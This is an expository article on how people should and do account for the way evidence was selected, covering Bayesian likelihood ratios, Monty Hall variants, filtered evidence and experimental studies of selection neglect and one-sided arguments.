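# How people account for the selection of the evidence they are shown

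## What difference does it make how evidence was selected?

People see little of the evidence that bears on their beliefs, and other people have selected most of what they do see. An editor chooses which stories go on the front page, a barrister chooses which exhibits to present, and a drug company chooses which trials to write up. Selection can also happen without anyone choosing, as when a telescope records only the stars bright enough for it to detect. The selection process is whatever determines which observations reach a person.

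Psychologists, economists, linguists and philosophers have all asked whether people take the selection of evidence into account when they learn from what others show them. Treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample is called selection neglect. Experimental results differ on how common it is. In many experiments people ignore what a filter has hidden, while in others they infer a lot from a speaker's choice of one example over another. Judging either response requires an account of how much the selection process should matter, which probability theory provides.

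### Updating and the likelihood ratio

The usual standard is Bayesian updating, a rule for changing one's mind whose core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. The encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms. A person's credences, or degrees of belief from 0 to 1, should add up to 1 across the rival possibilities. When new evidence arrives, the person should set the credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

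Evidence is usually just more probable if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, and it seldom rules either out. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable it is. (Skillful Reasoning's textbook chapter *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* calls this ratio the Bayes factor.) The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 4 ends at odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

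Suppose somebody shows you a red ball. The likelihood ratio should compare how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that this person would show you a red ball, given the balls they had to choose from. Using only the probability of a red ball would ignore how the person chose which ball to show.

### One red ball

Suppose a bag contains only red and blue balls. Either 80% or 20% of them are red, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone draws five balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and shows you one of the five, which is red.

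If the person picked blindly among the five, the probability of a red ball was 0.8 for a mostly red bag and 0.2 for a mostly blue one. Red was therefore four times as likely from a mostly red bag, and your belief that the bag is mostly red should rise to 80%.

Now suppose the person prefers red and shows you a red ball whenever they have drawn one. You will see red unless all five draws were blue. If the bag is mostly red, all five are blue with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so you see red with probability 0.99968. If the bag is mostly blue, all five are blue with probability 0.8⁵, about 0.328, so you see red with probability 0.672. The ratio is only about 1.49, so your belief that the bag is mostly red should rise to about 60%. If the person had drawn fifty balls, they would almost certainly have drawn at least one red ball even from a mostly blue bag, so seeing one should hardly change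 your belief.

If the same person shows a blue ball instead, all five must have been blue. That is 1,024 times as probable with a mostly blue bag as with a mostly red one, so belief in the mostly red bag falls to about 0.1%.

| Balls drawn by the red-preferring person | Belief in the mostly red bag after a red ball | After a blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 73% | 6% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.1% |
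| 10 | 53% | about one in a million |
| 50 | 50% | practically nil |

The lopsidedness arises because the average of the beliefs you might end up with, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each, must equal the belief you have before you see anything. With five draws, the red-preferring person shows red about 84% of the time, so red can change your belief only a little, and the rare blue must change it a lot. *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects* defines a selection effect as a change in how well the possible observations distinguish between hypotheses when one process of observation replaces another. Here, selection makes red weaker evidence than it would be from a blind pick, and blue stronger.

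All this assumes you know how many balls were drawn, including those you weren't shown. Outside puzzles, you often don't. If five draws and fifty seem equally likely, you have to average over the two cases, and your probability after seeing the red ball is about 54%.

### The host who knows where the car is

The best-known puzzle about selected evidence is the Monty Hall problem, which Steve Selvin posed in 1975 and Marilyn vos Savant made famous in a 1990 magazine column. On a game show, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers you door 2 instead. Most people think switching makes no difference. Vos Savant advised switching, and thousands of readers wrote to her about it. Many of them, including mathematicians, told her she was wrong.

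She was right, provided the host always opens one of the other doors and always reveals a goat. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, derives the answer from a simple form of Bayes' theorem. If several alternatives start out equally likely, their probabilities after an observation are proportional to how likely the observation is under each one. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the other doors and opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. Seeing him open door 3 therefore makes door 2 twice as probable as door 1, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

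Rosenthal then has the host slip on a banana peel and accidentally knock open a door that happens to hide a goat. The accident was equally likely to reveal a goat whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. Each of those doors now has a 1/2 probability of hiding the car, so switching gains nothing.

The probabilities change if the host follows a different rule for choosing which door to open. Fallis and Lewis (2026) work through several such rules in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The table gives the probabilities for a contestant who has picked door 1 and sees a goat behind door 3.

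| The host's rule | Chance of this sight if the car is behind door 1 | If it is behind door 2 | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, picks at random if both doors hide one | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other two doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, but avoids door 2 unless he must open it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reveals a goat only if the contestant has already picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

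The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door in every row. Many people get the wrong answer because they set the probability of door 3 to zero and scale up the other two, which looks like a correct use of Bayes' rule. Their mistake is leaving the host's choice out of the list of possibilities. "The car is behind door 1" needs splitting into "the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2" and "the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3", each with probability 1/6. Seeing door 3 open rules out the first of these, and the second is half as probable as "the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3", which has probability 1/3. Rescaling these two gives door 2 a probability of 2/3. Fallis and Lewis complain that popular explanations skip this step and rely on shortcuts, such as the idea that the probability of your own door cannot change because the host could not open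 it. That shortcut also gives 2/3 when the host opens doors at random, where that answer is wrong.

*Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019) describes a version of the problem that makes the right answer feel obvious. One of three tennis players is a professional who always beats the other two, who are equally matched amateurs. You guess that A is the professional. Then B plays C and wins. Hardly anyone would still think A and B equally likely to be the professional, because B was certain to win if B is the professional but had only a 50% chance if A is.

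### Chance, filters, teachers and persuaders

Nobody in the tennis match was trying to inform or mislead anyone. Some other selection processes do involve such an aim, and it helps to know which kind one is dealing with.

Chance selection is the simple case, in which taking the evidence at face value does no harm. A mechanical filter lets some observations through and blocks others, whatever anybody hopes to prove. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, discusses an example that the physicist Arthur Eddington gave in 1939. Suppose you cast a net into a pond and pull out a large fish. If the holes in the net are too wide to hold a small fish, your catch is no evidence that most of the fish in the pond are large. You would have caught a large fish whether or not most of them were, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Astronomers face the same problem with faint objects, which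 telescopes can fail to detect. Mantz (2019) describes a Bayesian remedy, which is to include the selection mechanism in the model of the data. The astronomer then has to model the sources the telescope missed as well as those it found.

Kotzen then changes one detail. A research assistant knows which sort of fish is in the majority and hands you a net to match, with wide holes if most of the fish are large. You catch a large fish with a wide-holed net. The fish itself still adds nothing once you know about the holes, but you can now infer from the holes that the pond contains mostly large fish. A common method of handling selection misses this because it takes the process of observation for granted. It compares P(E | H₁ and I) with P(E | H₂ and I), where E is the evidence, I the information about the process, and H₁ and H₂ the hypotheses. Kotzen instead treats the process as one more piece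 of evidence and compares P(E and I | H₁) with P(E and I | H₂). The two methods agree whenever the process is equally probable under both hypotheses, as with Eddington's net. They differ in the case of the assistant, and in the case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. Given that the prisoner is around to observe anything, he is certain to find himself alive, so the common method implies that his survival is no evidence that the squad missed on purpose, which is hard to believe. Kotzen's main interest is a dispute about whether a universe fit for life points to a designer, where intuitions are far less settled, but the support for the formula comes from the simpler cases.

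The assistant behaves rather like a teacher. Pedagogical sampling means choosing examples to teach the truth. Suppose the person with the bag knows which bag it is and wants you to know too. They show a red ball from the mostly red bag and a blue one from the mostly blue bag whenever the five draws allow it. One red ball from this person has a likelihood ratio of 3,124 and raises the probability that the bag is mostly red to 99.97%. The same ball raised it to only 60% under rhetorical sampling, which means choosing evidence to win agreement whatever the truth is.

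The motive behind a selection matters only through the rule it produces. If a chute too narrow for blue balls had released a red one whenever the five draws contained any, you would be left at 60%, just as you were with the persuader. Still, a motive is often the best clue to the rule, and a persuader, unlike a chute, can change the rule after learning that you have begun to discount red balls. The same reasoning about how probable a choice was under each hypothesis underlies the formulas for strong sampling and the Rational Speech Act model. In strong sampling, examples come at random from inside the category a person is learning. In the Rational Speech Act model, a listener reasons about why a speaker chose particular words.

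### True statements that mislead

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a clever arguer who wants to sell you a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but does not require a full account. The arguer truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. Each such statement looks like valid evidence, but if you take each at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make you believe anything.

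His solution is to update on the fact that a speaker following a particular method made the statement. He imagines a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with equal probability. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How strongly you should believe that the coin favours heads depends on the speaker's method. If the speaker chose those three flips beforehand and would have reported them however they landed, the report is eight times as likely if the coin favours heads, and your belief rises to 89%. If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three, it rises to about 59%. If the speaker always names every head, you have also learned that the other seven flips were tails, and your belief drops to 6%.

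A liar makes false statements, while a clever arguer makes true ones that mislead listeners who are mistaken about how they were selected. A listener who knows the selection method loses information but need not be deceived. The ban on lying also helps this listener. Seeing the red ball raised your probability from 50% to 60% only because the person would have had to show a blue ball if there had been no red one. If they had been free to paint a ball red, you would have stayed at 50%.

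Commenters on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* disagreed about when belief in an arguer's claim should fall. One reader held that you should start out sceptical as soon as you know whom you are listening to. Yudkowsky replied that belief starts at 50%, climbs with each point, and drops sharply when the arguer stops, because only then do you learn that there are no more points to come. Another commenter added that a run of weak points counts against the claim even before the arguer stops, since people tend to lead with their best. The same commenter said that if lightning killed the arguer after the opening sentence, you should be back at about one half, because the silence would not show that the arguer had run out of points.

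Courts try to solve the problem by having two sides argue. In the theory Yudkowsky describes, one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. He thinks this works nearly as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but much worse for questions with many sides. The result also depends on how much each side may present. If one person who prefers red and another who prefers blue share the same five balls and may show one each, about two times in three they will show one red and one blue, and you will know no more than you did before.

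He also warns against the opposite error of dismissing any unwelcome argument because somebody filtered it. Filtered evidence, such as the blue stamp, is still evidence. People who bristle at an argument usually already know the case, including their own side's best points, so they have no reason to infer from it that more evidence for their side exists.

### A filter inside one's own attention

A listener can allow for the clever arguer because the listener knows, or can guess, that someone is selecting the evidence. In *Can Selection Effects on Experience Influence its Rational Role?*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel considers a person who doesn't know that any selection is happening. An experimenter shows you a crowded picture, asks you to find all the sad faces, then all the happy ones, and tells you each time that you succeeded. The experimenter then asks you to find everything red. Without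 your knowing it, a hope that red things are square steers your attention, so you overlook every red thing of another shape and conclude that all the red things in the picture are square. Siegel calls this the perverse scenario. In the bad-luck scenario, you have no such hope and miss the same shapes by accident. Do the red squares you saw support your conclusion equally well in both scenarios?

Someone who knew about the hope would give your report no weight, because you would have reported only red squares whatever the picture contained. But you do not know about the hope. Evidentialists, who hold that a belief is rational if it fits the person's evidence, seem bound to say that your belief is rational, because your experiences are the same and so is your well-earned confidence in your searching.

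Siegel denies that the two searchers are equally reasonable, and argues that evidentialists can deny it too. Each glimpse of a red square remains a good reason to believe that *that* thing is a red square. The problem lies in the longer experience of searching and ceasing to find any more, which presents the squares as all the red things there are. The searcher's hope produced that experience much as wishful thinking produces a belief. A belief formed that way cannot properly support further beliefs, and Siegel thinks such an experience has the same defect, because experiences, like beliefs, endorse a view of how things are. Her argument depends heavily on that comparison. We do not ordinarily criticise people for having irrational experiences, and she accepts that this practice would have to change. Someone who declines to change it can say that the two searchers are equally reasonable but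 that one has a less reliable method.

Siegel's more lifelike example is a hiring committee that sees the real weaknesses of candidates from an outgroup but not their strengths. She leaves open how often this happens, which is a question for experiment. She also treats the reverse case, in which you see that the mustard jar in the fridge is nearly empty, but what you see doesn't affect your beliefs. A friend told you the jar was full, and you want the friend to be right. Siegel thinks the experience keeps its force as evidence, so your belief that the jar is full is less well founded than it was before you opened the fridge.

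The disagreement over the red squares concerns people who had no way of knowing about the filter, so it matters to anyone who wants to call selection neglect a mistake. Experimenters can avoid the disagreement by telling participants how the evidence was selected, because even the evidentialist agrees that people who know this should allow for it.

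## Do people correct for a filter they have been told about?

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) explained a filter to participants at the University of Bonn. The filter was a computer rule that worked rather like a news feed favouring stories its reader already agrees with. Participants could start only after answering questions about the rule correctly, so anyone who later ignored it had understood it at the start.

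### A source that agrees with you

The computer draws six numbers (Enke calls them signals) at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant sees one signal and guesses whether the average of the six is above or below 100. A computerised source then reveals all the remaining signals on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there are fewer than three of these, it adds randomly chosen signals from the other side to make three. The participant then estimates the average of all six, and can earn up to €18 for accuracy.

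In one task the first signal was 150, so the sensible guess was "above 100". The source then showed 110, 150 and 110 and hid two other signals. It hid only signals that contradicted the guess, so each hidden signal had to be 50, 70 or 90. These values were equally likely and average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6, or 110, whereas the four visible signals average 130.

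A control group saw the same four signals plus a 70 in place of each missing one, so they had the same information without having to infer it. Enke compared 38 people in this group with 74 who had to account for the missing signals themselves. In this task, the control group's estimates averaged 109.8, while the other group's averaged 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible signals.

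To compare tasks, Enke gives each estimate a neglect score, which is 0 for the right answer and 1 for the average of the visible signals. An estimate of 120 in the task above scores 0.5. Across all eight tasks, people with missing signals averaged 0.49. The gap between them and the control group was 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the statistical method. Their estimates were worth €6.33 on average, against €10.32 for the control group.

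An average near one half could mean that everybody corrects halfway, or that some correct fully and others not at all. Enke gave each person the score that matched the most of their eight answers. When he pooled the original task with two close variants, about 60% of participants scored either 0 or 1. In the control group, 80% scored 0.

The split is less clean than it sounds, because people's answers were noisy. The typical participant's answers fitted the assigned score in only three of the eight tasks. Enke counts someone as having a stable rule if at least three answers fit, and 53% of participants met this standard. Of those, 87% either corrected exactly or ignored the missing signals completely, which is a little under half of all participants. Hardly anyone consistently corrected partway. The less consistent participants had an average score of 0.35, so they also leaned towards the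 visible numbers, but not by a steady amount.

Carelessness explains little of this neglect. People with missing signals spent an average of 48 seconds on a task, and the control group spent 52. From the weak link between time and accuracy, Enke calculates that someone who ignored the missing signals entirely would need about four more minutes per task to reach the right answer. People with better school grades neglected the missing signals less. Practice did not help, even though Enke gave one group six extra tasks and told them the true average and their earnings after each round.

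### Did the missing signals come to mind?

People may neglect the missing signals because they never think of them, or because they think of them but cannot work out how to account for them. Enke ran further versions of the task, with 72 to 75 people in each, in which only one of these explanations predicts a change in behaviour.

One version of the experiment had no filter but still hid some signals. Participants saw four of eight signals, picked at random by the computer, and estimated the average of all eight. The best guess for each hidden signal was 100, so someone whose visible signals averaged 130 should have answered 115. Many people instead averaged only the signals they saw, and the distribution of neglect scores was statistically indistinguishable from the original one. This suggests that the logic of filtering was not people's only difficulty.

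That result rules out reasoning about the filter as the only difficulty, but it does not quite show that participants had forgotten the hidden signals. Someone who thinks about the hidden signals but assumes they resemble the visible ones gives the same answer as someone who forgets them, since adding four more signals of 130 to an average of 130 leaves it at 130.

Enke then made the arithmetic harder while keeping the correction just as easy. In two versions of the task, 70 was the only number below 100, so anyone who had guessed high knew that every missing signal was a 70. The high numbers were all 130 in one version, and 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the other. A participant might see 130 four times in the first version, or 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the second, and in both cases needed to add two 70s. Neglect was higher with the varied numbers, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. A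 third version kept the varied numbers but cut the number of draws from six to two, so a participant might see only a 150, and neglect fell by a similar amount. The median score was zero in both of the easier versions.

Enke thinks that working on the visible numbers uses up attention that people might otherwise have given to the missing ones. People given the awkward numbers spent longer on the task, so they had not given up sooner.

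In the most direct test, a line on the screen and at the end of the instructions reminded one group to also pay attention to the draws the source did not show. The reminder did not indicate what those draws were or how to use them. This group's median neglect score was 0.10 and its average was 0.30, while both were 0.50 in a new group doing the original task. Most people also had the knowledge they needed. When Enke asked what ten numbers would average if all were above 100, and then if all were below, almost 80% answered correctly.

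This is good evidence that many participants had overlooked the missing signals, although a hint from an experimenter also implies that ignoring something would be a mistake. The remaining neglect suggests that some people remembered the missing signals but did not know how to account for them.

Enke (2017), in a working paper of the same title, had already found a similar pattern with a slightly different task. The participant and five computer players each received a signal and joined a red or a blue group according to whether it was above or below 100. Participants then saw mainly the signals of their own group. They tended either to correct fully or to neglect the missing signals. Harder arithmetic made neglect more common, and a reminder reduced it. Enke also tested whether disagreement would reduce neglect. Participants saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same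 information, and could then change their own. Most kept their original answer, including those who had ignored the missing signals. Those participants tended to be confident in their approach.

### Red balls shown, blue balls mostly hidden

A simpler filter gave a very different result. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant a virtual urn of 100 balls. The urn was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red balls, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, putting each back before drawing the next. It showed every red ball, but showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. Participants then guessed how many balls in the urn were red, and won €10 if their guess in a randomly chosen round was right.

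Suppose you see two red balls in the first round and nothing else. If you know the rule, you can tell that the other three balls were blue, so 40% of the draws were red and you should guess 40. If you take what you see at face value, every ball seems to have been red, so you would guess 60, the highest number available.

The researchers varied what participants knew about the filter, with 62 people in each group. About a third of the guesses should be 60, and the average guess should be about 37.

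| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 | Average guess | Share who won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 38.2 | 54.8% |
| That some of the five draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% | 46.0 | 46.8% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 48.0 | 38.7% |

People who knew the exact rule were unbiased on average, but only 57% of their guesses matched a perfect reasoner's. About 16% of their guesses were better explained by taking the visible balls at face value than by correct reasoning. Most of their mistakes had other causes, such as looking only at the latest round.

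López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that this group did much better than Enke's participants, who also knew the rule, because the task was easier. They did not test this explanation. Their filter never hides a red ball and the number of draws is fixed, so participants can divide the number of red balls they have seen by five times the number of rounds. They can ignore the blue balls and don't have to estimate what a missing ball might be. Enke's results with easier numbers fit this explanation, since the typical participant there showed no neglect.

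The middle group's behaviour is harder to judge. These people knew that the computer drew five balls and did not show them all, but at the start they had no reason to think that it favoured red over blue. Taking the evidence at face value is defensible in the first round but not by the tenth. By then the computer will have shown, on average, about 20 red balls and 3 blue ones from an urn with 40 red balls. Even with 60 red balls in the urn, a random sample that lopsided would turn up only about one time in 200. Yet this group guessed 60 more and more often as the rounds went by. They also became more confident, and were about as confident as the people who knew the rule.

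A careful reasoner could sometimes go wrong here too. Suppose a participant who hasn't been told about hidden draws wonders whether the computer is hiding some balls or just drawing a different number each time. Participants whose urn has only 10 red balls see no balls in about a third of rounds. An empty round is easy to explain if the computer drew no balls, whereas the real filter produces one only if all five balls are blue and all five stay hidden. Such rounds can therefore make a careful reasoner more confident that there is no filter. This explanation doesn't work for people with 60 red balls in their urn, because the balls they see should eventually reveal the filter, yet they took the visible balls at face value just as often as everyone else.

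### Learning only from projects that went ahead

Outside the laboratory, other people's decisions often determine what evidence someone sees. People can ask parents what having children is like or founders how their companies did, but nobody can report on a company that was never founded. In 2018 the economist Philippe Jehiel proposed a theory of how this leads to overoptimism. People who go ahead with a project usually have a private reason to expect it to work, so the projects that others can observe are better than average. Someone who treats the success rate of these projects as typical will be too willing to invest, and will look overconfident without having an inflated opinion of their own ability.

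Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, tested the theory with dice. A project is three rolls of a ten-sided die, and it succeeds if they total at least 22. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so it is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 29%. Each investor sees only one of the three rolls. The chance of success is 28% if that roll is an 8 and 36% if it is a 9, so investors who care only about average earnings should invest on a 9 or a 10, which is 20% of the time.

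Participants knew how the dice worked and could have calculated this without any data. They also saw records of projects that two other players had invested in, sorted by the value of the die the participants could see. The other players had each seen a different die.

Suppose the others invest whenever their own die shows at least 6, and your die shows a 6. The true chance of success is 15%. But every project in your records was backed by another investor whose die showed at least 6, and 30% of those projects succeeded, which is just enough to make investing look worthwhile. If everyone reasons this way, they all invest on a 6 or higher, which keeps the records misleading. In Jehiel's theory, naive investors therefore settle into investing half the time.

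The theory also predicts that naive investors will invest even more if one of the other players is a computer that sees all three dice and invests only in projects that will succeed, because the records then look even better. If all the players see the same die, the records should do no harm, because the decision to invest doesn't depend on the two dice that nobody saw.

Barron and colleagues ran the experiment in Berlin with 48 people in each condition. The table shows how often participants invested in the last five of twenty rounds.

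| Records available to participants | Predicted for naive investors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All projects, whether or not anyone invested | 20% | 28% |
| Only projects with investors, who saw different dice | 50% | 36% |
| The same, but one investor is the all-seeing computer | 58% | 42% |
| Only projects with investors, who saw the same die | 20% | 29% |

A fully rational investor would invest 20% of the time in every row. The observed differences follow the predicted order, which is hard to explain unless many participants took the records at face value. But the differences are much smaller than predicted. Hiding the projects that nobody invested in raised investment by 8 percentage points, compared with the predicted 30. Knowing how the dice worked seems to have reduced investment, because another group who saw the same kind of records without knowing the rules for success invested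 more.

People also invested too often when the records were complete, perhaps because they enjoy investing. To separate that enjoyment from beliefs about the chances of success, Barron and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online in 2022 and 2023 for a shorter version of the experiment with a single round of decisions. Each person also made the same choices in two lotteries, one with the true chances of success and one with the chances a person would estimate by ignoring the filter. In the main group of about 200 people, 47% invested exactly as often in the dice task as in the lottery with the misleading chances. Only 3% matched the lottery with the true chances but not the other one.

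Another 25% invested even more often than in the lottery with the misleading chances, so the records cannot be the whole explanation. People who saw no records also invested too much in this version. The researchers therefore added a version in which a total of 17 was enough for success. In that version, people who saw no records behaved more like someone who knew the true chances. Of those who saw records, 48% again matched the misleading lottery exactly, which makes it much more likely that the records were misleading them.

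Using two dice instead of three reduced naivety, but much of it remained. With three dice, neither of two prompts reduced it. One group answered leading questions meant to make them think about the problem differently, and another saw a table of how many projects earlier participants had invested in, which made it plain that some projects were missing.

Enke's reminder worked much better, probably because the tasks differed. Once Enke's participants remembered that a signal was missing, most could work out that it was worth about 70 or 130. In the other task, remembering the projects that nobody invested in was not enough for participants to tell how many would have succeeded. They had to set the records aside and calculate the chances from the dice. People can therefore fail to correct for a filter because they overlook it or because they cannot work out the correction, and a reminder helps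 only with the first problem.

### The naive intuitive statistician

Enke relates his results to an older idea in cognitive psychology, the naive intuitive statistician. Klaus Fiedler and Peter Juslin edited a book on this approach in 2006, and Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson applied it to confidence in 2007. On this account, people are fairly good at working out the average, proportion or spread of the observations they have, but wrongly assume that the same figures hold for the whole population. This causes errors even without a filter. For example, a small sample usually varies less than the population it comes from, so people who rely on it will be too sure of their estimates.

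Much of the evidence fits the view that people who neglect a filter never ask where their sample came from. Enke's control group, which had nothing to infer, gave nearly perfect answers. Many of those who neglected the missing signals gave exactly the average of the visible ones, so their arithmetic was correct. They did the same when signals were hidden at random.

In the urn study, López-Pérez and colleagues also gave participants puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which psychologists use to measure how willing people are to stop and think. Among people who did not know the exact rule, those who did well on the puzzles tended to follow the visible proportion of red balls more closely, and so were more likely to overestimate the number of red balls. The trend was clear only in the group that knew some draws were hidden. This is surprising, because if neglect came from sloppy thinking,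 the more reflective people should have been less biased. Having studied statistics made no consistent difference.

But the account does not predict when people will stop being naive, and many did in these experiments. Some of Enke's participants corrected fully without help, and a single line of text brought others close to the right answer. People who knew the exact rule for the urn showed no overall bias. The account also does not explain why awkward numbers should make anyone more likely to forget a 70. To cover these cases, Enke has to add that people have limited attention, and that how much is left for the filter depends on the task.

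*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), a theoretical paper on deciding when to stop searching, includes a population in which some people neglect selection completely and the rest not at all, a mixture inspired by Enke's results. Its author expects neglect to be rare when the data carry obvious reminders that something is missing, as they do in the paper's main setting. Enke's reminder supports this expectation, but the failed prompts in the dice experiment are evidence against it when the correction is hard to work out. Economic models should therefore not assume that the share of people who neglect selection in one task will be similar in another, and Enke himself warns against treating neglect as a fixed trait.

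## What happens when people hear only one side?

Much of the evidence that people disagree about consists of arguments and stories. Enke's participants only had to allow for missing numbers, but people can't assign a number to an argument they haven't heard. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) therefore asked people to predict something that could be counted, the votes of others who had read both sides of a legal dispute.

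### Predicting how a jury voted

The researchers adapted six short cases from real ones. In one, a union representative called David Thornton visits a drugstore to talk to its staff. The manager tells him to see them in a back room during their breaks, a rule that the union contract allows but the store has never enforced. Thornton refuses, and the police handcuff him for trespassing. He is not convicted, and he sues for false arrest. His side argues that the store had let him talk to staff on the shop floor for three years and had him arrested only to intimidate him. The store argues that the contract gave the manager the right to enforce the rule.

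The participants were 137 students. About a quarter served as the jury, who read the background and both sides' arguments for all six cases and voted. The others read the background for every case, but saw only the plaintiff's arguments in two, only the defendant's in two, and neither side's in the other two. Everyone estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were supposed to be 90% sure contained the true number.

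The missing side was hard to overlook. The instructions repeatedly said that the jury had seen more and that chance had decided which side each student would read. The arguments also added no facts to the background, so even a student who read only Thornton's side knew that the contract allowed the manager's rule.

| What the students read | Estimated votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Width of the 90% range | Average error, in votes |
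|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Both sides' arguments | 11.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 |

In all six cases, students who read the plaintiff's side predicted more votes for the plaintiff than students who read the defendant's side. The gap averaged 2.8 votes and ranged from 0.5 to 5.9. It tended to be widest when both sides had persuasive arguments of similar strength, but six cases are too few to be sure.

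Students who read one side also gave narrower ranges than the jury, so they were more confident despite having less information. The jury predicted better than students who read the plaintiff's arguments, but no better than those who read the defendant's. Students who read the defendant's arguments were partly lucky. Slightly fewer than half of the jurors actually voted for the plaintiff, and every other group overestimated the number, so leaning towards the defendant brought estimates close to the truth.

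When 203 students watched actors deliver longer, livelier arguments of nearly four minutes a side, the gap between those who heard only the plaintiff and those who heard only the defendant grew to almost five votes.

### Was the lean a mistake?

Readers who know that a page comes from the plaintiff's side should expect it to favour the plaintiff. The page should raise their estimate of the plaintiff's chances only if it is more persuasive than they expected, and a weak page should lower that estimate. Someone could therefore defend the students by saying that both sides argued better than the background had led them to expect, in which case readers of either side would have been right to move towards it. McKenzie, Lee and Chen later studied disputes in which the second side's case turned out to be weak.

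The last experiment makes this defence hard to accept. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 students one side of each of two cases. Before making their predictions, half of the students had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of readers of the two sides was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 votes with it.

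On average, the students who got the question expected the other side to be only slightly weaker, at 2.8 on a five-point scale where 3 means equal. The students who did not get it would presumably have said much the same, so their gap of seven votes probably arose because they had hardly considered the other side, not because they had decided it had little to say.

The question may also have worked as a hint, as Enke's reminder may have done. It did not indicate which way students should move their estimates, but students who had just ticked "equal" may have felt awkward about predicting a landslide.

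The extra confidence is harder to explain as a failure to think of the other side. It was small, about 0.7 votes on the width of the range, but the filmed arguments produced a difference of the same size. Brenner and colleagues think that people's confidence depends mainly on how coherent their information is, an idea from Daniel Kahneman and Tversky. In their view, one side's story is coherent, and hearing the other side's arguments makes it less so. They cite earlier work by Peterson and Pitz, in which people predicting how many games a baseball team would win gave wider ranges after learning facts that pointed to different outcomes, such as good pitching and poor hitting.

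When the researchers asked students directly, 60% said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, and 25% said they would be less confident. Most people seem to accept that seeing half of the evidence should leave them less sure, but the ranges they gave did not follow that principle.

### A school with half the arguments missing

Brenner's participants knew that a side was missing, but people often don't know this. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, describe a driver who gets annoyed at the car in front for lingering at a stop sign, until a mother with a pushchair comes into view. The two drivers would have agreed about waiting if both had seen her.

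The researchers recruited 1,261 people online in the United States to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other groups each read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side. The researchers did not tell these two groups that there were other arguments.

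About 88% of people who had read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. All the groups rated their information as equally adequate and themselves as equally competent to decide. People who had read only one side were more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65 in the control group.

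This result looks like the pattern in the jury experiments, but it is much weaker evidence of bad reasoning. Gehlbach and colleagues themselves raise the objection that participants naturally assumed they had enough information, because they had no way of knowing that anything was missing. They reply that real life is often like this. That is a good reason to think the experiment describes something common, but it does not show that the participants made a mistake.

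If you assume the article covers the main considerations, you should be more confident after reading three reasons to merge and none against than after reading three on each side. The most you could be faulted for is trusting the article to be complete, which may be a sensible default. In Oxford Internet Institute's *Beyond Misinformation* (2025), a recorded pair of talks, Reed Orchinik describes experiments on people's tendency to assume that information is true. The tendency shrank, and sometimes reversed, in settings where much of the information was unreliable. These experiments were about truth, but people might learn in the same way how far to trust an article to be complete.

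The adequacy ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because participants rated whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, as well as whether there was enough of it. An article with half of the arguments can be just as relevant and believable as the full version. Participants also didn't think they knew everything, since their curiosity to read a second article averaged 70 out of 100.

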